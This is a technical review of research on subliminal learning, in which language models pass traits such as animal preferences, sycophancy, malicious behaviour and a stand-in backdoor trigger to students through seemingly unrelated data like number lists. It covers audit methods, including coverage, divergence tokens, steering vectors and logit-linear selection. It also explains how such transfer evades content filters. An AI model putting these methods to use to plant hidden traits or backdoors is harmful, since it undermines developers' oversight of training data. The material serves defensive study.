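If the teacher is a fine-tuned model, gradients computed at its own weights are poorly suited to scoring its outputs. A model's loss gradient averages exactly to zero on text sampled from its own probabilities, because those probabilities already match the distribution the text came from. Individual outputs still have nonzero gradients, but they mostly cancel over a large dataset. Filtering the text or changing the prompt makes the cancellation imperfect. The gradients do not cancel in this way for a teacher that got its trait from a system prompt, because that teacher has the base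 model's weights and the student trains without the prompt.

The teacher is more useful as a source for the query. Paulo and colleagues computed both their query and their scores from the misaligned model at the end of training, so their method diagnoses misalignment after it has occurred. An auditor could instead sample answers from the teacher, grade them the same way and take the gradient of those answers at the base model.

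The auditor can get the remaining inputs by training a trial student. Even a short run like Xia and colleagues' warm-up supplies later checkpoints and Adam's running averages, and a longer one may produce answers that show the trait. By that point, the auditor can also test for the trait directly by asking the trial student for its favourite animal.

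## Predicting transfer from the student's first gradient step

The difference between a fine-tuned teacher's weights and its base model's gives the direction the teacher moved as it acquired its trait. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) used this direction in the most direct test so far of the first premise, that a score computed before training tracks the effect of training. The score, which Madl named coverage, measures how closely the student's first update on the teacher's data matches that direction.

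### How coverage works

Let θ₀ be the starting weights that teacher and student share, and let Δ be the teacher's displacement, its final weights minus θ₀. Let d₀ be the negative gradient, at θ₀, of the loss the student will minimize on the teacher's data. Under plain gradient descent on the full dataset, d₀ is the direction of the student's first step. Coverage is the cosine between the two:

coverage = d₀·Δ / (‖d₀‖ ‖Δ‖)

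Coverage is gradient similarity with the teacher's displacement, Δ, in place of the query gradient. The auditor doesn't have to name the trait, but needs a teacher fine-tuned from the student's base. Coverage is undefined for a teacher that got its trait from a system prompt, like Feng and colleagues' cat-loving teacher, because the prompt doesn't change the weights, so Δ is zero.

The first update is closely related to the displacement. Suppose the student has to match a vector of teacher outputs on each input x, and the loss is half the squared error. Let J(x) be the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes as each weight changes. Then d₀ is the average over inputs of

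J(x)ᵀ [teacher's output on x − starting model's output on x]

If the teacher has not moved far, the difference in brackets is about J(x)Δ. Substituting it gives

d₀ ≈ FΔ, where F is the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)

F is a Gauss–Newton matrix like the one in the influence function, computed on the inputs and outputs the student will train on. When the student learns from full token probabilities, the softmax adds a matrix between J(x)ᵀ and J(x). This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the argument below still holds.

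F keeps the parts of the teacher's displacement that affect the outputs and suppresses the rest. Suppose a teacher moved two weights by (3, 4), and its outputs on some dataset depend only on the first. The student's first update is then proportional to (3, 0), and coverage is 3/5, or 0.6. If the outputs were a hundred times more sensitive to that weight, the gradient would be far larger, but coverage would still be 0.6.

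### Why a student cannot start by moving away from its teacher

Taking the dot product of d₀ ≈ FΔ with Δ gives

d₀·Δ ≈ ΔᵀFΔ = the average of ‖J(x)Δ‖²

Because a squared length cannot be negative, a small enough step on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's or at right angles to that direction, never away. Cloud and colleagues proved this theorem, which holds for any inputs, including random noise. The right-angle case occurs only if, to first order, the teacher's displacement leaves its outputs on all of those inputs unchanged.

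If the teacher took one small gradient step on a loss that rewards the trait, Δ points down the slope of that loss. A student step with a positive component along Δ moves towards the teacher's weights and so lowers the same loss, even though the student never sees the data behind it. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* by tracking the model's predictions instead of its weights. They derived the change in the student's predictions as the correction the teacher received, multiplied by a positive semi-definite matrix. Such a matrix can change a vector's length but cannot turn it by more than a right angle.

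The theorem makes it hard to sort a teacher's outputs into clean and tainted, because every input contributes its own term, ‖J(x)Δ‖², which is never negative. If the student trains on full token probabilities, then to first order no teacher output moves it away from the trait, and outputs differ only in how far they move it toward the trait. With sampled text, a single sequence can move the student away from the trait by chance, but the average over many samples cannot. Coverage is one number for a whole dataset, so an auditor can use it to accept or reject the dataset but needs a score for each output or token to choose which outputs to delete.

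The guarantee also assumes plain gradient descent. Adam rescales the update, which can change its component along Δ from positive to negative.

### Forecasts in a small image classifier

Madl first tested coverage in a set-up that Cloud and colleagues devised. The teacher is a small network that learns to classify MNIST images, which are small grey pictures of handwritten digits. It has ten outputs for the digits and a few auxiliary outputs that play no part in its training. The student starts from the same random weights and learns only to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. Although it never trains on digit images or labels, it classifies digits with accuracy well above the 10% expected by chance.

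The amount of transfer depends on the noise. Madl tried 54 kinds of noise, varying properties such as average brightness and the balance of coarse and fine patterns, and compared several predictors with the student's eventual accuracy on real digits. The average errors below come from forecasting each condition with a curve fitted to the others.

| Predictor | Spearman correlation with accuracy | Average error, in percentage points |
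|---|---|---|
| Coverage | +0.95 | 5.6 |
| Raw overlap with the teacher's direction, without dividing by the update's length | −0.10 | 14.9 |
| Length of the first gradient | −0.36 | 14.9 |
| Fall in the student's training loss (known only after training) | −0.13 | 14.9 |

Always guessing the average accuracy also gives an error of 14.9 points, so coverage was the only useful predictor. Gradient length ranked the conditions worse than chance because noise with a strong overall brightness produces large gradients but little transfer. When transfer is defined as accuracy above 30%, which 25 of the 54 conditions reached, coverage had an AUROC of 0.997.

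A correlation found after the fact can overstate how well a method predicts, so Madl also fixed forecasts for five new kinds of noise before training any student on them. The average error was 5.9 points. For one of the five, noise made of fine detail, coverage gave a forecast of 81.5%, and the student reached 82.5%. Madl had expected this noise to transfer little because digits are smooth shapes, but digits also have edges, which the teacher had learned to use.

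Changing coverage also changed transfer. Changing the proportions of two kinds of noise, while keeping their overall strength constant, raised coverage from 0.012 to 0.042 and student accuracy from 12% to 54%. When teacher and student started from different random weights, their overlap was zero or negative in every direction tested, and student accuracy stayed at chance.

These cosines are very small. A first update almost at right angles to the teacher's path was enough for accuracy above 80%, so the score alone does not give a predicted accuracy. The conversion from score to accuracy came from students already trained on other kinds of noise, so even this successful screen requires some trial students. The correlation was also weaker, at 0.45, in a small transformer trained on images.

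Li and colleagues found that the choice of inputs matters in a language model too, though they did not compute coverage there. They used different prompts to generate training data from a Qwen2.5-7B teacher biased toward cats. Students chose the cat in 90.8% of answers after training on responses to random-number prompts, 63.1% after gibberish and 34.3% after medical questions, compared with 3.2% without the bias. The teacher's bias was the same each time, so a forecast based on the teacher alone would have missed the difference.

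### From the first step to the rest of training

Neither coverage nor the theorem applies beyond the student's first step, and both assume that the teacher has stayed close to the starting point it shares with the student. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, tested this limit by raising the teacher's learning rate in the digit experiment. The student reached 49.9% accuracy when the teacher's learning rate was 0.001, 27.5% at 0.003, and only chance at 0.01. The teacher trained at 0.01 still classified 94.8% of digits correctly, but it had moved too far from the shared starting point for the student to learn the task from it. Madl found that the approximation d₀ ≈ FΔ also weakened as teachers trained for longer, with the cosine between its two sides falling from 0.98 to 0.87.

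The evidence is stronger for the student's later steps. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) compared the gradient of the student's training loss with the gradient of its loss on real digits throughout training, over 100 runs. The cosine between the two was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075. Removing the shared component from each step reduced digit accuracy from 55.3% to 10.1%, while the student matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before. The weak alignment therefore produced the transfer.

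Li and colleagues explain how such a faint signal can add up. Each student update contains a part that cannot oppose the teacher's learning, mixed with larger disturbances from weight drift and unrelated examples. Over many steps, the disturbances tend to cancel while the consistent part accumulates.

This helps a forecast based on the first step, but it makes the signal hard to measure in a large model. Xia and colleagues' compression adds an error of about 0.011 to a single cosine, which is larger than the average alignment here.

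Kitkana and Arora also tried a fading penalty like the one that reduced transfer in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*. Accuracy fell only to 49.0%, because learning sped up again as the penalty faded.

Later training on other data can make a correct forecast wrong. In *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, Xu (2026) took the change that a teacher's data had made to a Qwen student's weights and optimizer averages, and carried it through three different continuations of training. Its average effect on the behaviour was −0.658, +0.008 and +0.658 respectively. A developer who fine-tunes on other data after distillation would need a forecast that accounts for that data.

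### Single-word traits in language models

For language models, Madl used a simple trait, a raised probability of one chosen token, such as "seven" or "owl". The teacher was a base model fine-tuned to favour that token. The student started from the same base and learned to match the teacher's full token probabilities on sequences of random tokens. The loss left out the chosen token, so training never directly rewarded the student for producing it. Even so, the token's average probability on neutral prompts rose from less than 0.01% to 51% in Pythia-410M and 62% in Qwen3.5-0.8B.

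The trait transfers because of how a language model computes its logits. Each token's logit is the dot product of its output vector with the model's final internal state. The vocabulary is far larger than the number of dimensions in that state, so many output vectors have to point in similar directions. A teacher that favours "seven" also gives more probability to "six", "eight" and "nine". As the student learns to give those tokens more probability, its internal state shifts in a direction that makes "seven" more likely too.

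Two interventions support this account. When the loss excluded the trait token and the 100 tokens with the most similar output vectors, the student's probability fell from 49% to 3%. Excluding 100 random tokens of similar frequency changed nothing. Madl also edited the trained student's output vector for the trait token to remove whatever it shared with its neighbours. The probability fell from about 50% to below 0.1%, while an edit of the same size in random directions had no effect.

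The result also fits Blank and colleagues' claim that a single direction in the model's internal activity carries the trait. One such direction accounted for 99.5% of the variance in how much each token's logit rose. The shift in internal state and the similar output vectors are two stages of the same process.

A content filter that deletes the sensitive word would miss this transfer. When the traits were brand names, the student assigned the deleted name an average probability of 40%, about 2,500 times its starting value.

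However, masked-token distillation differs considerably from training on lists of numbers. The neighbours stay in the loss, and for a trait such as "owl" they include words like "eagle", which a person could recognize. Madl therefore ran a version closer to the original experiments. A teacher with a favourite digit wrote number sequences, and the student trained on them, again with the favourite left out of the loss. The digit's probability on neutral prompts rose about 110-fold, but only to 1.7%. Editing its output vector removed the effect completely. Similar output vectors therefore contribute to the effect when the data are numbers, but Madl does not claim that they are the main cause.

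### Transfer between different base models

The theorem requires teacher and student to start from the same weights. Otherwise, the gap between their outputs reflects every difference between the two models, not just the one the trait made, and d₀·Δ can have either sign. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues' student in the digit experiments reached 75.2% accuracy with shared starting weights and 9.5%, which is chance, without them. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the requirement is general. On its account, a teacher turns a bias into a shift in its outputs essentially at random, so only a student with the same internal structure can recover the same bias from that shift.

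This rule does not hold for language models. Madl trained a student built on a separate Pythia-410M that had been pretrained on deduplicated data. Coverage was 0.07, compared with 0.29 for the student that shared the teacher's base, and a rule learned from the digit experiment would have classified the data as safe. Yet the single-token trait transferred in full. In eight comparisons across several teacher strengths, the student that shared the teacher's base never acquired more of the trait than the other student. The trait also transferred undiminished to RedPajama-INCITE-3B, which differs in size and pretraining and shares only Pythia's tokenizer.

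This is probably because separately trained models learn similar relations between words. For each trait token, Madl listed the 40 tokens with the closest output vectors in each of the two Pythia models. On average, 66% of the tokens on either list were on both. A trait can therefore transfer to a student that doesn't share the teacher's weights if, for example, the student's output vectors for "six" and "eight" are also close to its vector for "seven".

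Tang and colleagues found the same thing in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in 13 of the 30 the student acquired more of it from the other model than from a teacher built on its own base. When they removed the names of ten animals from the loss, almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, though some transfer remained between copies of the same model. Related words seem to account for most of the transfer between different models here, while a shared base allows transfer in another way.

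A shared base matters much more when the training data is lists of numbers, which contain no animal names to learn from. In Tang and colleagues' Pythia experiments, sharing starting weights mattered more than sharing the order of the pretraining data. With the same starting weights and a different order, 47% of students exceeded every control, with a median gain of 6.0 percentage points among those that did. With different starting weights and the same order, only 16% did, with a median gain of 1.9 points. Some transfer also occurred between models in the OLMo family that differed in both starting weights and pretraining text. There, 37% of students exceeded every control, with a median gain of 2.5 points, compared with 86% and 9.6 points for copies of the same model. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models.

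Some experiments find no transfer between different models. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to count letters better, and students built on the same Qwen model gained at least 16.8 percentage points from training on its answers to ordinary instructions. A student built on Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5% after training on the Qwen answers, against 9.3% for its control. Blank and colleagues suggest that transfer between models is weak because the direction that carries a trait has components specific to one model, and these tie the trait to unrelated data such as numbers.

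The theorem requires the teacher and student to share a base model, but traits can transfer even when they don't. A developer who distils on token probabilities therefore cannot assume that a teacher from another model family is safe.

### Coverage as a screen for language models

To test coverage as a screen, Madl chose 50 trait tokens for each of two models, without regard to how likely they were to transfer, and counted a trait as transferred if its probability rose above 30%. Coverage separated the traits that transferred from those that did not with an AUROC of 0.94 in Pythia-1B, but 0.49, no better than chance, in Qwen3.5-0.8B.

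In Qwen, coverage missed 70% of the harmful traits at a threshold that flagged 20% of the harmless ones. If 40 of 100 traits transfer, as in Madl's sample, it would catch 12 of those 40 and miss 28, and it would also flag 12 of the 60 harmless traits. Flagging a fifth of all traits at random would catch 8 and also flag 12 harmless ones. Coverage did better in Pythia, but only 7 of the 50 traits transferred there, so that result rests on few cases.

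Even the Pythia result may not be safe to rely on. Madl distinguishes between predictive, mechanistic and deployable screens. A predictive screen's scores correlate with transfer across traits in one model. A mechanistic screen measures something that transfer depends on, so changing the score changes transfer. A deployable screen has a fixed threshold with a known miss rate for a trait nobody has identified, possibly in a different model.

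In the digit experiment, coverage was both predictive and mechanistic, because changing the noise moved coverage and transfer together. In Pythia it was only predictive. Moving to a different base lowered coverage by 0.18 on average but left transfer about the same, and the change in a token's coverage had almost no correlation with the change in its transfer (0.02). It is unclear why coverage correlates with transfer in Pythia at all. Pythia uses separate vectors for reading and writing tokens while Qwen uses one set for both, but the two models also differ in architecture, vocabulary and size.

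Madl tried to restore the conditions under which coverage works by training a pretrained model to match its teacher on random auxiliary outputs instead of the vocabulary. With all 16 sets of outputs, a student that shared the teacher's base acquired more of the trait than one that did not. Coverage ranked the sets moderately well, with a correlation of 0.53. These results support the idea that the route a trait takes determines whether coverage can predict its transfer. But the effect was small, with the trait's probability averaging 4.8% with a shared base and 1.6% without one.

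If similar output vectors carry the trait, an obvious alternative is to measure that similarity. On six hand-picked pairs of tokens in Qwen, the measure correctly predicted which token would transfer more every time. On the 50 tokens chosen without regard to similarity, its AUROC was 0.41 in Qwen and 0.58 in Pythia. The measure succeeded on the six pairs because the tokens picked differed sharply in similarity, and any screen tested on a few striking examples can look better than it is for the same reason.

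Coverage did succeed at the narrower task of identifying which of six traits the student would acquire. Given six possible teacher directions, it identified the correct trait in every case. An auditor with a short list of suspected traits, and a teacher for each, could use it this way.

Simpler methods predict transfer surprisingly well. Blank and colleagues extracted a direction from the teacher's internal activity and added it to the untrained student's as the student ran. Traits that did not appear in the student under this test, such as a fondness for raccoons or giraffes, also failed to transfer, and the correlation across traits was 0.75. Tang and colleagues found a similar relationship, but it disappeared once they controlled for how strongly the teacher showed the preference. Measuring the teacher's preference takes less compute, but it requires knowing which preference to look for.

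A teacher's bias can be a poor predictor of how much bias its students will acquire. In Tang and colleagues' on-policy experiments, teachers learned from synthetic documents to favour bears. When the statements about bears came at the start of each document instead of the end, the teacher was about as biased, but its students acquired much less of the bias.

Numerical precision is another training setting that none of these scores accounts for. In Madl's experiments, storing the student's weights in a 16-bit format throughout training cut the trait's probability in Pythia from 51% to 4%. The usual mixed-precision recipes, which keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, did not produce this drop.

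All these traits were artificial, with one planted in each teacher, and the screening tests used models of about a billion parameters. Madl tested only one representative trait in the study's largest model, which had 6.9 billion parameters. It transferred as strongly as in the smaller models, so the route through the vocabulary does not seem to weaken with scale up to that size. It is unknown whether coverage predicts transfer in larger models.

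### A behaviour that depends on the prompt

Developers worry about broader dispositions than a raised probability for one token, so Madl tested sycophancy, or agreeing with users whether or not they are right, in Google's Gemma-3-1B. A model that merely says "yes" more often would look sycophantic, so Madl measured the increase in agreement with false claims minus the increase in agreement with true ones.

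The student learned to match the teacher's token probabilities on prompts containing factual claims, with words of agreement and correction left out of the loss. It acquired about 0.63 of the teacher's effect. Also leaving out tokens with similar output vectors reduced this only to 0.59, though doing so had nearly eliminated the single-token traits.

The behaviour is mostly in the body of the network (all the weights except the output vectors). Training only the body transferred 0.66 of the effect, and training only the output vectors transferred at most 0.21. Results were similar in Qwen2.5-3B and for the opposite habit of contradicting the user. The prompts contained claims to agree or disagree with, so this is a weaker form of hidden transfer than learning sycophancy from lists of numbers.

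Coverage ought to work when the body carries the behaviour, as it did in the digit experiment. Coverage was positive, at about 0.06, roughly a thousand times what a random direction would give. But it stayed between 0.04 and 0.09 across very different training data, and deliberately varying it did not consistently raise or lower transfer. No threshold could separate safe data from unsafe. In the digit network, a score of 0.056 had corresponded to 82% accuracy, so the raw number means little outside the model used to calibrate it.

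Madl found part of the reason by examining trained students. When he removed the component of their weight changes that lay along the teacher's direction, 80% to 88% of the sycophancy remained. Most of the behaviour had reached the student along directions that coverage does not measure, and Madl did not identify those directions.

### Scanning the student after training

Single-token traits are easy to find once a student exists. Madl's scan compares the student's token probabilities on neutral prompts with those of placebo students, which are trained in the same way from teachers without a trait, and flags the token whose probability has risen most abnormally. It works without the teacher or the name of the trait. Its AUROC was 0.999 in Pythia and 0.996 in Qwen, even for traits that had reached a probability of only 0.03%. The trait token was among the top five in all 32 students of each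 family, although that share fell to 80% in a later test. The auditor could then edit the token's output vector to remove the trait.

The scan works because a token excluded from the training loss still has a raised probability in the finished model. Since the scan needs a finished model, it can't screen that student's data before training, but an auditor could run it on a trial student first. The placebo students add to the compute required. The most careful version of the scan used 30 of them and still raised false alarms on 6.7% of clean students.

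The scan could not identify sycophancy. It detected something unusual about the student, but no single token corresponded to the behaviour, and editing the output vectors of the flagged tokens left the sycophancy unchanged. Madl also planted a harmless stand-in for a backdoor, a secret trigger that made the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Students acquired this policy almost intact. The scan picked up a side effect, a general rise in words of compliance, but could not reveal the policy itself because neutral prompts never contain the trigger.

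## Which outputs and tokens carry the trait

Coverage applies only to whole datasets. Removing only the harmful outputs depends on the second premise, that particular outputs or tokens carry the trait. Researchers have looked for these outputs and tokens by counting numbers, by leaving tokens out of the training loss and by editing the student's internal activity. The signal is concentrated at a few positions within each output, but nobody has found a small set of outputs that carries it.

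### Numbers linked to an animal

In the simplest account, each animal is linked to particular numbers. *It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) calls this token entanglement. As with single-word traits, the idea is that tokens share directions in the model's internal state, so raising the probability of "owl" may also raise the probability of an unrelated number such as 087. A teacher that prefers owls would then write 087 slightly more often, and a student that learned to do the same would, through the same link, become more likely to answer "owl".

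To find the linked numbers, Zur and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B to love an animal, asked for its favourite, and looked up which number had the highest probability as an answer. They then did the reverse, without any training. When they told the model that it loved the number 23, the probability of "cat" rose from 1% to 90%. Prompts like this worked for 12 of 18 animals, while fine-tuning on number sequences worked for 7, and the two methods shared several successes and failures. For most animals, the linked numbers were also more common in that animal's training data than in the data for other animals, so counting numbers was often enough to identify the teacher's favourite, though not when it was the elephant.

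The order of the numbers also matters, so a screen needs more than a list of suspicious numbers. A commenter on the forum version of *It's Owl in the Numbers* pointed to an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues rearranged the numbers in their datasets. Transfer fell drastically, even though rearranging numbers within a response doesn't change how often each one appears.

Tang and colleagues got a different result in small base models. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's 10,000 completions. They then replaced every number in an unbiased model's completions with one drawn at random in proportion to those counts, so the order of the numbers carried no information. Across four traits and three versions of Pythia-160M, these sequences still produced 40% to 92% as much transfer as the teacher's own. In four OLMo models with a billion parameters each, tested only on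 the elephant trait, the figure was 5% to 36%. Individual numbers evidently carry more of the trait in some models than in others.

Zur and colleagues expected the numbers linked to an animal to be unlikely tokens, and tested this by letting a GPT-4.1 nano teacher write only tokens with a probability above 5%. The success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%, so the tokens above that cutoff must carry part of the signal. In Tang and colleagues' on-policy experiments, transfer was strongest when the loss covered only the teacher's 5 to 30 most likely tokens at each position, although these tokens sometimes included words related to the animal.

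It is also unclear why the numbers and animals are linked. Other commenters objected that Zur and colleagues had not measured whether the output vectors for "owl" and 087 are similar, and that random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions barely overlap. Some links may be meaningful. One commenter traced a weak association between owls and 121 to a nineteenth-century book of American birds, which shows the snowy owl on plate 121.

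*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) distinguishes four possible meanings of a link between an animal and a number. The two may become more likely together, their output vectors may be similar, the animal may be readable from the model's internal state, or that state may control the answer. Evidence for one does not establish the others. The measurements also depend on whether a model stores a number as one token or several. In two Qwen models, an apparent reversal of the relationship disappeared when the comparison covered only numbers of the same length. Madl tested the role of output vectors by giving a trained student substitute vectors with a chosen degree of similarity. Greater similarity produced a larger rise in the trait token's logit (correlation 0.73), but the experiment concerned single-word traits, not lists of numbers.

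### Positions where teachers disagree

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that transfer does not require entangled tokens. According to Blank and colleagues, it persisted when the student trained only on tokens not entangled with the animal. Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different biases would predict different next tokens.

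An auditor could find the divergence tokens by giving an owl-loving teacher's list to teachers that love cats, dogs or lions and checking where their predictions differ. The teachers agree at most positions, for instance on where the commas go. Schrodi and colleagues masked the divergence tokens, which kept them in the text as context for later tokens but removed them from the loss, so the student never learned to predict them. Most of the transfer then disappeared. Training only on the divergence tokens preserved the transfer.

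This account fits the rearrangement experiment, because whether a number is a divergence token depends on what comes before it. It may also explain why repeating a small dataset works less well than adding new examples. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* notes that repeating 10,000 examples only repeats the same divergence tokens.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measured how concentrated the signal is. Their measure, the preference gap of a response r, is the amount by which a trait prompt raises its log-probability:

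G(r) = log P(r | trait prompt) − average of log P(r | neutral prompt)

The average is over several neutral prompts. When a teacher with the trait prompt writes the responses, the expected gap equals an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences, so it cannot be negative, although a single response can have a negative gap. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so each token has its own share of the gap.

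Ignoring signs, the five tokens with the largest shares accounted on average for 67% of a sequence's total in 7,288 number sequences from an owl-loving teacher, and 71% in 7,404 sequences from a malicious teacher. Responses in a similar pool were about 39 tokens long, so five tokens are roughly an eighth of a response. Some concentration is unsurprising because punctuation is almost certain under any prompt and so contributes almost nothing to the gap. Liu and colleagues did not retrain students without these five tokens, so the causal evidence comes from Schrodi and colleagues' masking experiments.

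These results are good evidence that the signal is concentrated in certain tokens within sequences, but they do not show that some sequences matter far more than others. If nearly every list has a few influential tokens, deleting a few bad outputs would achieve little, and an auditor would have to mask tokens throughout the dataset.

### A single direction in the student

Blank and colleagues looked inside the network for what carries the trait. A steering vector shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. They calculated the teacher's steering vector as the average difference in internal activity between the model with the trait prompt and the same model with a neutral prompt, measured at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. The student's vector is the average difference between the fine-tuned student and the starting model, both with a neutral prompt. Over the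 first 1,000 training steps, the student's vector became steadily more aligned with the teacher's. In students trained on unbiased numbers, the cosine similarity between the two vectors stayed around 0.1.

Four interventions tested whether the vectors cause the transfer.

| Test | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's vector, necessity | Keep the trait prompt but remove the vector while the teacher writes | The student acquires almost none of the trait |
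| Teacher's vector, sufficiency | Add the vector to a teacher that has no trait prompt | The student acquires the trait |
| Student's vector, necessity | Reset the student's activity along the vector to the starting model's level | More than half of the trait disappears |
| Student's vector, sufficiency | Add the vector to the untrained model | The trait appears, though less strongly in Qwen than after fine-tuning |

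The teacher's vector therefore accounts for nearly all of the signal in the data, while the student's vector accounts for much but not all of the change in the student's behaviour. In another experiment, students trained on numbers generated by steered teachers learned the steering vector even when it was random, but their behaviour changed noticeably only when the vector had a clear meaning.

A single direction is compatible with divergence tokens. A shift in the teacher's activations changes its choice of number at only a few positions, and those choices carry information about the shift to the student. A single direction is harder to reconcile with entanglement as the main cause. Blank and colleagues point out that students with a preference for cats never name the cat as their least favourite animal, whereas a simple link between number tokens and "cat" should make that answer more likely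 too.

Nief and colleagues tested where in the text the student's change takes effect by applying its trained LoRA matrices at only some tokens. The preference reappeared when they applied the matrices only at tokens that the training and test prompts share, such as the system prompt and chat-format markers. It disappeared when they applied them only at the other tokens. The student's new preference therefore depends on changes at the shared tokens, even though the number tokens supply the training signal.

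*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe) partly disagrees with Blank and colleagues. It compares teachers biased by a steering vector with teachers biased by a prompt. Students of the steered teachers acquired a shift that closely matched the vector, with a peak at the layer where the researchers had applied it. Students of the prompted teachers showed no such peak, although their preferences changed at least as much. Training a steering vector directly on the prompted teachers' data also failed.

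Hadley and Gultepe derived their vectors from requests such as "Tell me about cats" and measured the student's shift across its completions. Blank and colleagues derived theirs from the trait prompt and measured at the start of the reply. Either the choice of vector or the place of measurement could explain why the two studies disagree, but nobody has tested this.

Both studies found traces of the vector in gradients before any training. Hadley and Gultepe report that the starting model's average gradient on a steered teacher's numbers correlates with the teacher's vector, while its internal activity on the same numbers does not. Blank and colleagues found a small alignment for a prompted teacher, after averaging over 1,024 prompts and comparing with unbiased numbers. These results are encouraging for gradient-based screens, but an alignment found in an average may be far too weak to rank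 single sequences.

### Selecting ordinary data with a trait prompt

A trait can also come from data that no biased teacher wrote. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, started with existing preference data, in which each prompt p comes with a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻. Fine-tuning on such pairs makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The researchers then selected pairs using a system prompt s that describes the trait. For each response, they calculated how much that prompt changes the log-probability:

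Δ(p, r) = log P(r | s, p) − log P(r | p)

Logit-linear selection scores each pair as Δ(p, r⁺) − Δ(p, r⁻) and keeps the pairs with the highest scores. Suppose an instruction to answer in Spanish raises the log-probability of a preferred English response from −40.0 to −39.6 and lowers that of the rejected response from −35.0 to −35.1. The pair then scores 0.4 − (−0.1) = 0.5.

A student fine-tuned on pairs selected with such a prompt answered in Spanish, although the original dataset contained no Spanish. The same method gave students a preference for an animal or the persona of an evil ruler.

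Logit-linear selection is an attribution score that requires no gradients. It relies on an observed regularity in language models, that the log-probability of a response is approximately the dot product of two vectors:

log P(r | s, p) ≈ ψ(p, r)·φ(s)

Here ψ depends on the prompt and response, and φ on the system prompt. Vectors with around 10,000 dimensions give a good approximation, although there are vastly more possible texts. A response's score is then roughly ψ(p, r)·d, where d = φ(s) − φ(no prompt) is the direction in which the trait prompt moves the model.

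Liu and colleagues' analysis connects this to training. Let z be the student's position in the same space under its usual prompt. The loss on r is about −ψ(p, r)·z, and a small gradient step with learning rate η moves z by ηAψ(p, r). The matrix A describes how easily changes to the weights can move z in each direction. The student's movement towards the trait is therefore

η d·Aψ(p, r)

Logit-linear selection leaves out A and keeps d·ψ(p, r), similar to how the gradient dot product leaves out the inverse curvature in an influence function. An auditor can compute d·ψ(p, r) by running the base model on each response with and without the trait prompt.

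Most responses are unrelated to the trait, so their scores are close to zero. Aden-Ali and colleagues argue that selecting many small scores of the same sign produces a large total. They expect the method to be less effective on ordinary fine-tuning data than on preference pairs, because ordinary fine-tuning data covers fewer directions. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* reports that transfer from selected preference pairs grows with LoRA rank, whereas transfer from number sequences shrinks.

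The effects cross model families, unlike most transfer through numbers. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, Shetty (2026) says this is likely because linear relationships among the log-probabilities are consistent across language models. Pairs that correlate with a trait in one model may then do so in another. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used the method to select subsets of the preference dataset Tulu 2.5 that produced sycophancy or misalignment, and these effects also transferred to different student models.

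An auditor with a prompt that describes the trait could use the same score to remove the highest-scoring examples. But these experiments weaken the premise that individual outputs are harmful on their own. Every selected pair was harmless in the original dataset, and the trait came from the choice of which pairs to keep.

### Weak scores that add up

Liu and colleagues' preference gap is nearly the same score, but it uses neutral prompts instead of no prompt. They tested how well it predicts drift, their term for a student's movement towards the trait. They measured drift by how much more probability the student gave to a fixed set of answers that expressed the trait than to answers that did not.

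Gradient similarity, with drift as the query, correctly predicted how a single training step on a sequence would change the drift measure. The prediction for each sequence was the dot product of its gradient with the gradient of the drift measure. For 1,000 sequences at a time, these predictions agreed closely with the changes measured after an actual training step on each sequence. The preference gap predicted the measured effect poorly, with a correlation between 0.05 and 0.27 across two models and two traits.

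The gap predicted drift much better for groups of sequences than for individual ones. Liu and colleagues sorted the data into ten groups by gap, trained a student on each for 200 steps, and found correlations of 0.77 to 0.85 between a group's average gap and its student's drift. Part of the improvement comes from averaging over about 700 sequences, which removes most of the noise in individual scores. Each comparison also included only ten students, all with the same random seed. Liu and colleagues do not claim that their account determines the effect of any single example.

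Drift affects the students' behaviour. Adding a penalty that kept the drift of Qwen2.5-7B students near zero reduced the rate at which they named the owl from 30.7% to 1.7%, and the rate of malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4%.

They also trained separate students on six groups of 10,000 sequences and measured how often each student showed the trait.

| Group, by preference gap | Qwen, owl | Qwen, malicious | Llama, owl | Llama, malicious |
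|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 15.7% | 36.4% | 8.7% | 4.5% |
| Second | 16.3% | 41.4% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Third | 0.8% | 32.7% | 0.2% | 5.1% |
| Fourth | 0.4% | 13.0% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Fifth | 0.1% | 15.6% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Lowest | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.9% |

In Qwen, the score separates harmful data from harmless data fairly well, but the harm extends beyond a few extreme examples. Training on the 10,000 highest-scoring sequences produced only slightly more malicious answers than training on 10,000 random sequences, which gave a rate of 31.3%. The difference was clearest for the lowest-scoring group, which produced no malicious answers. In Llama, the score barely separated malicious data from the rest. Each figure comes from one training run.

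The teacher that wrote the numbers in the owl results preferred cats. Selecting the lists that an owl prompt made more likely was still enough to raise the students' owl rate to about 16%, from 1.1% in the untrained model. As with logit-linear selection, the students acquired a preference that the teacher did not have.

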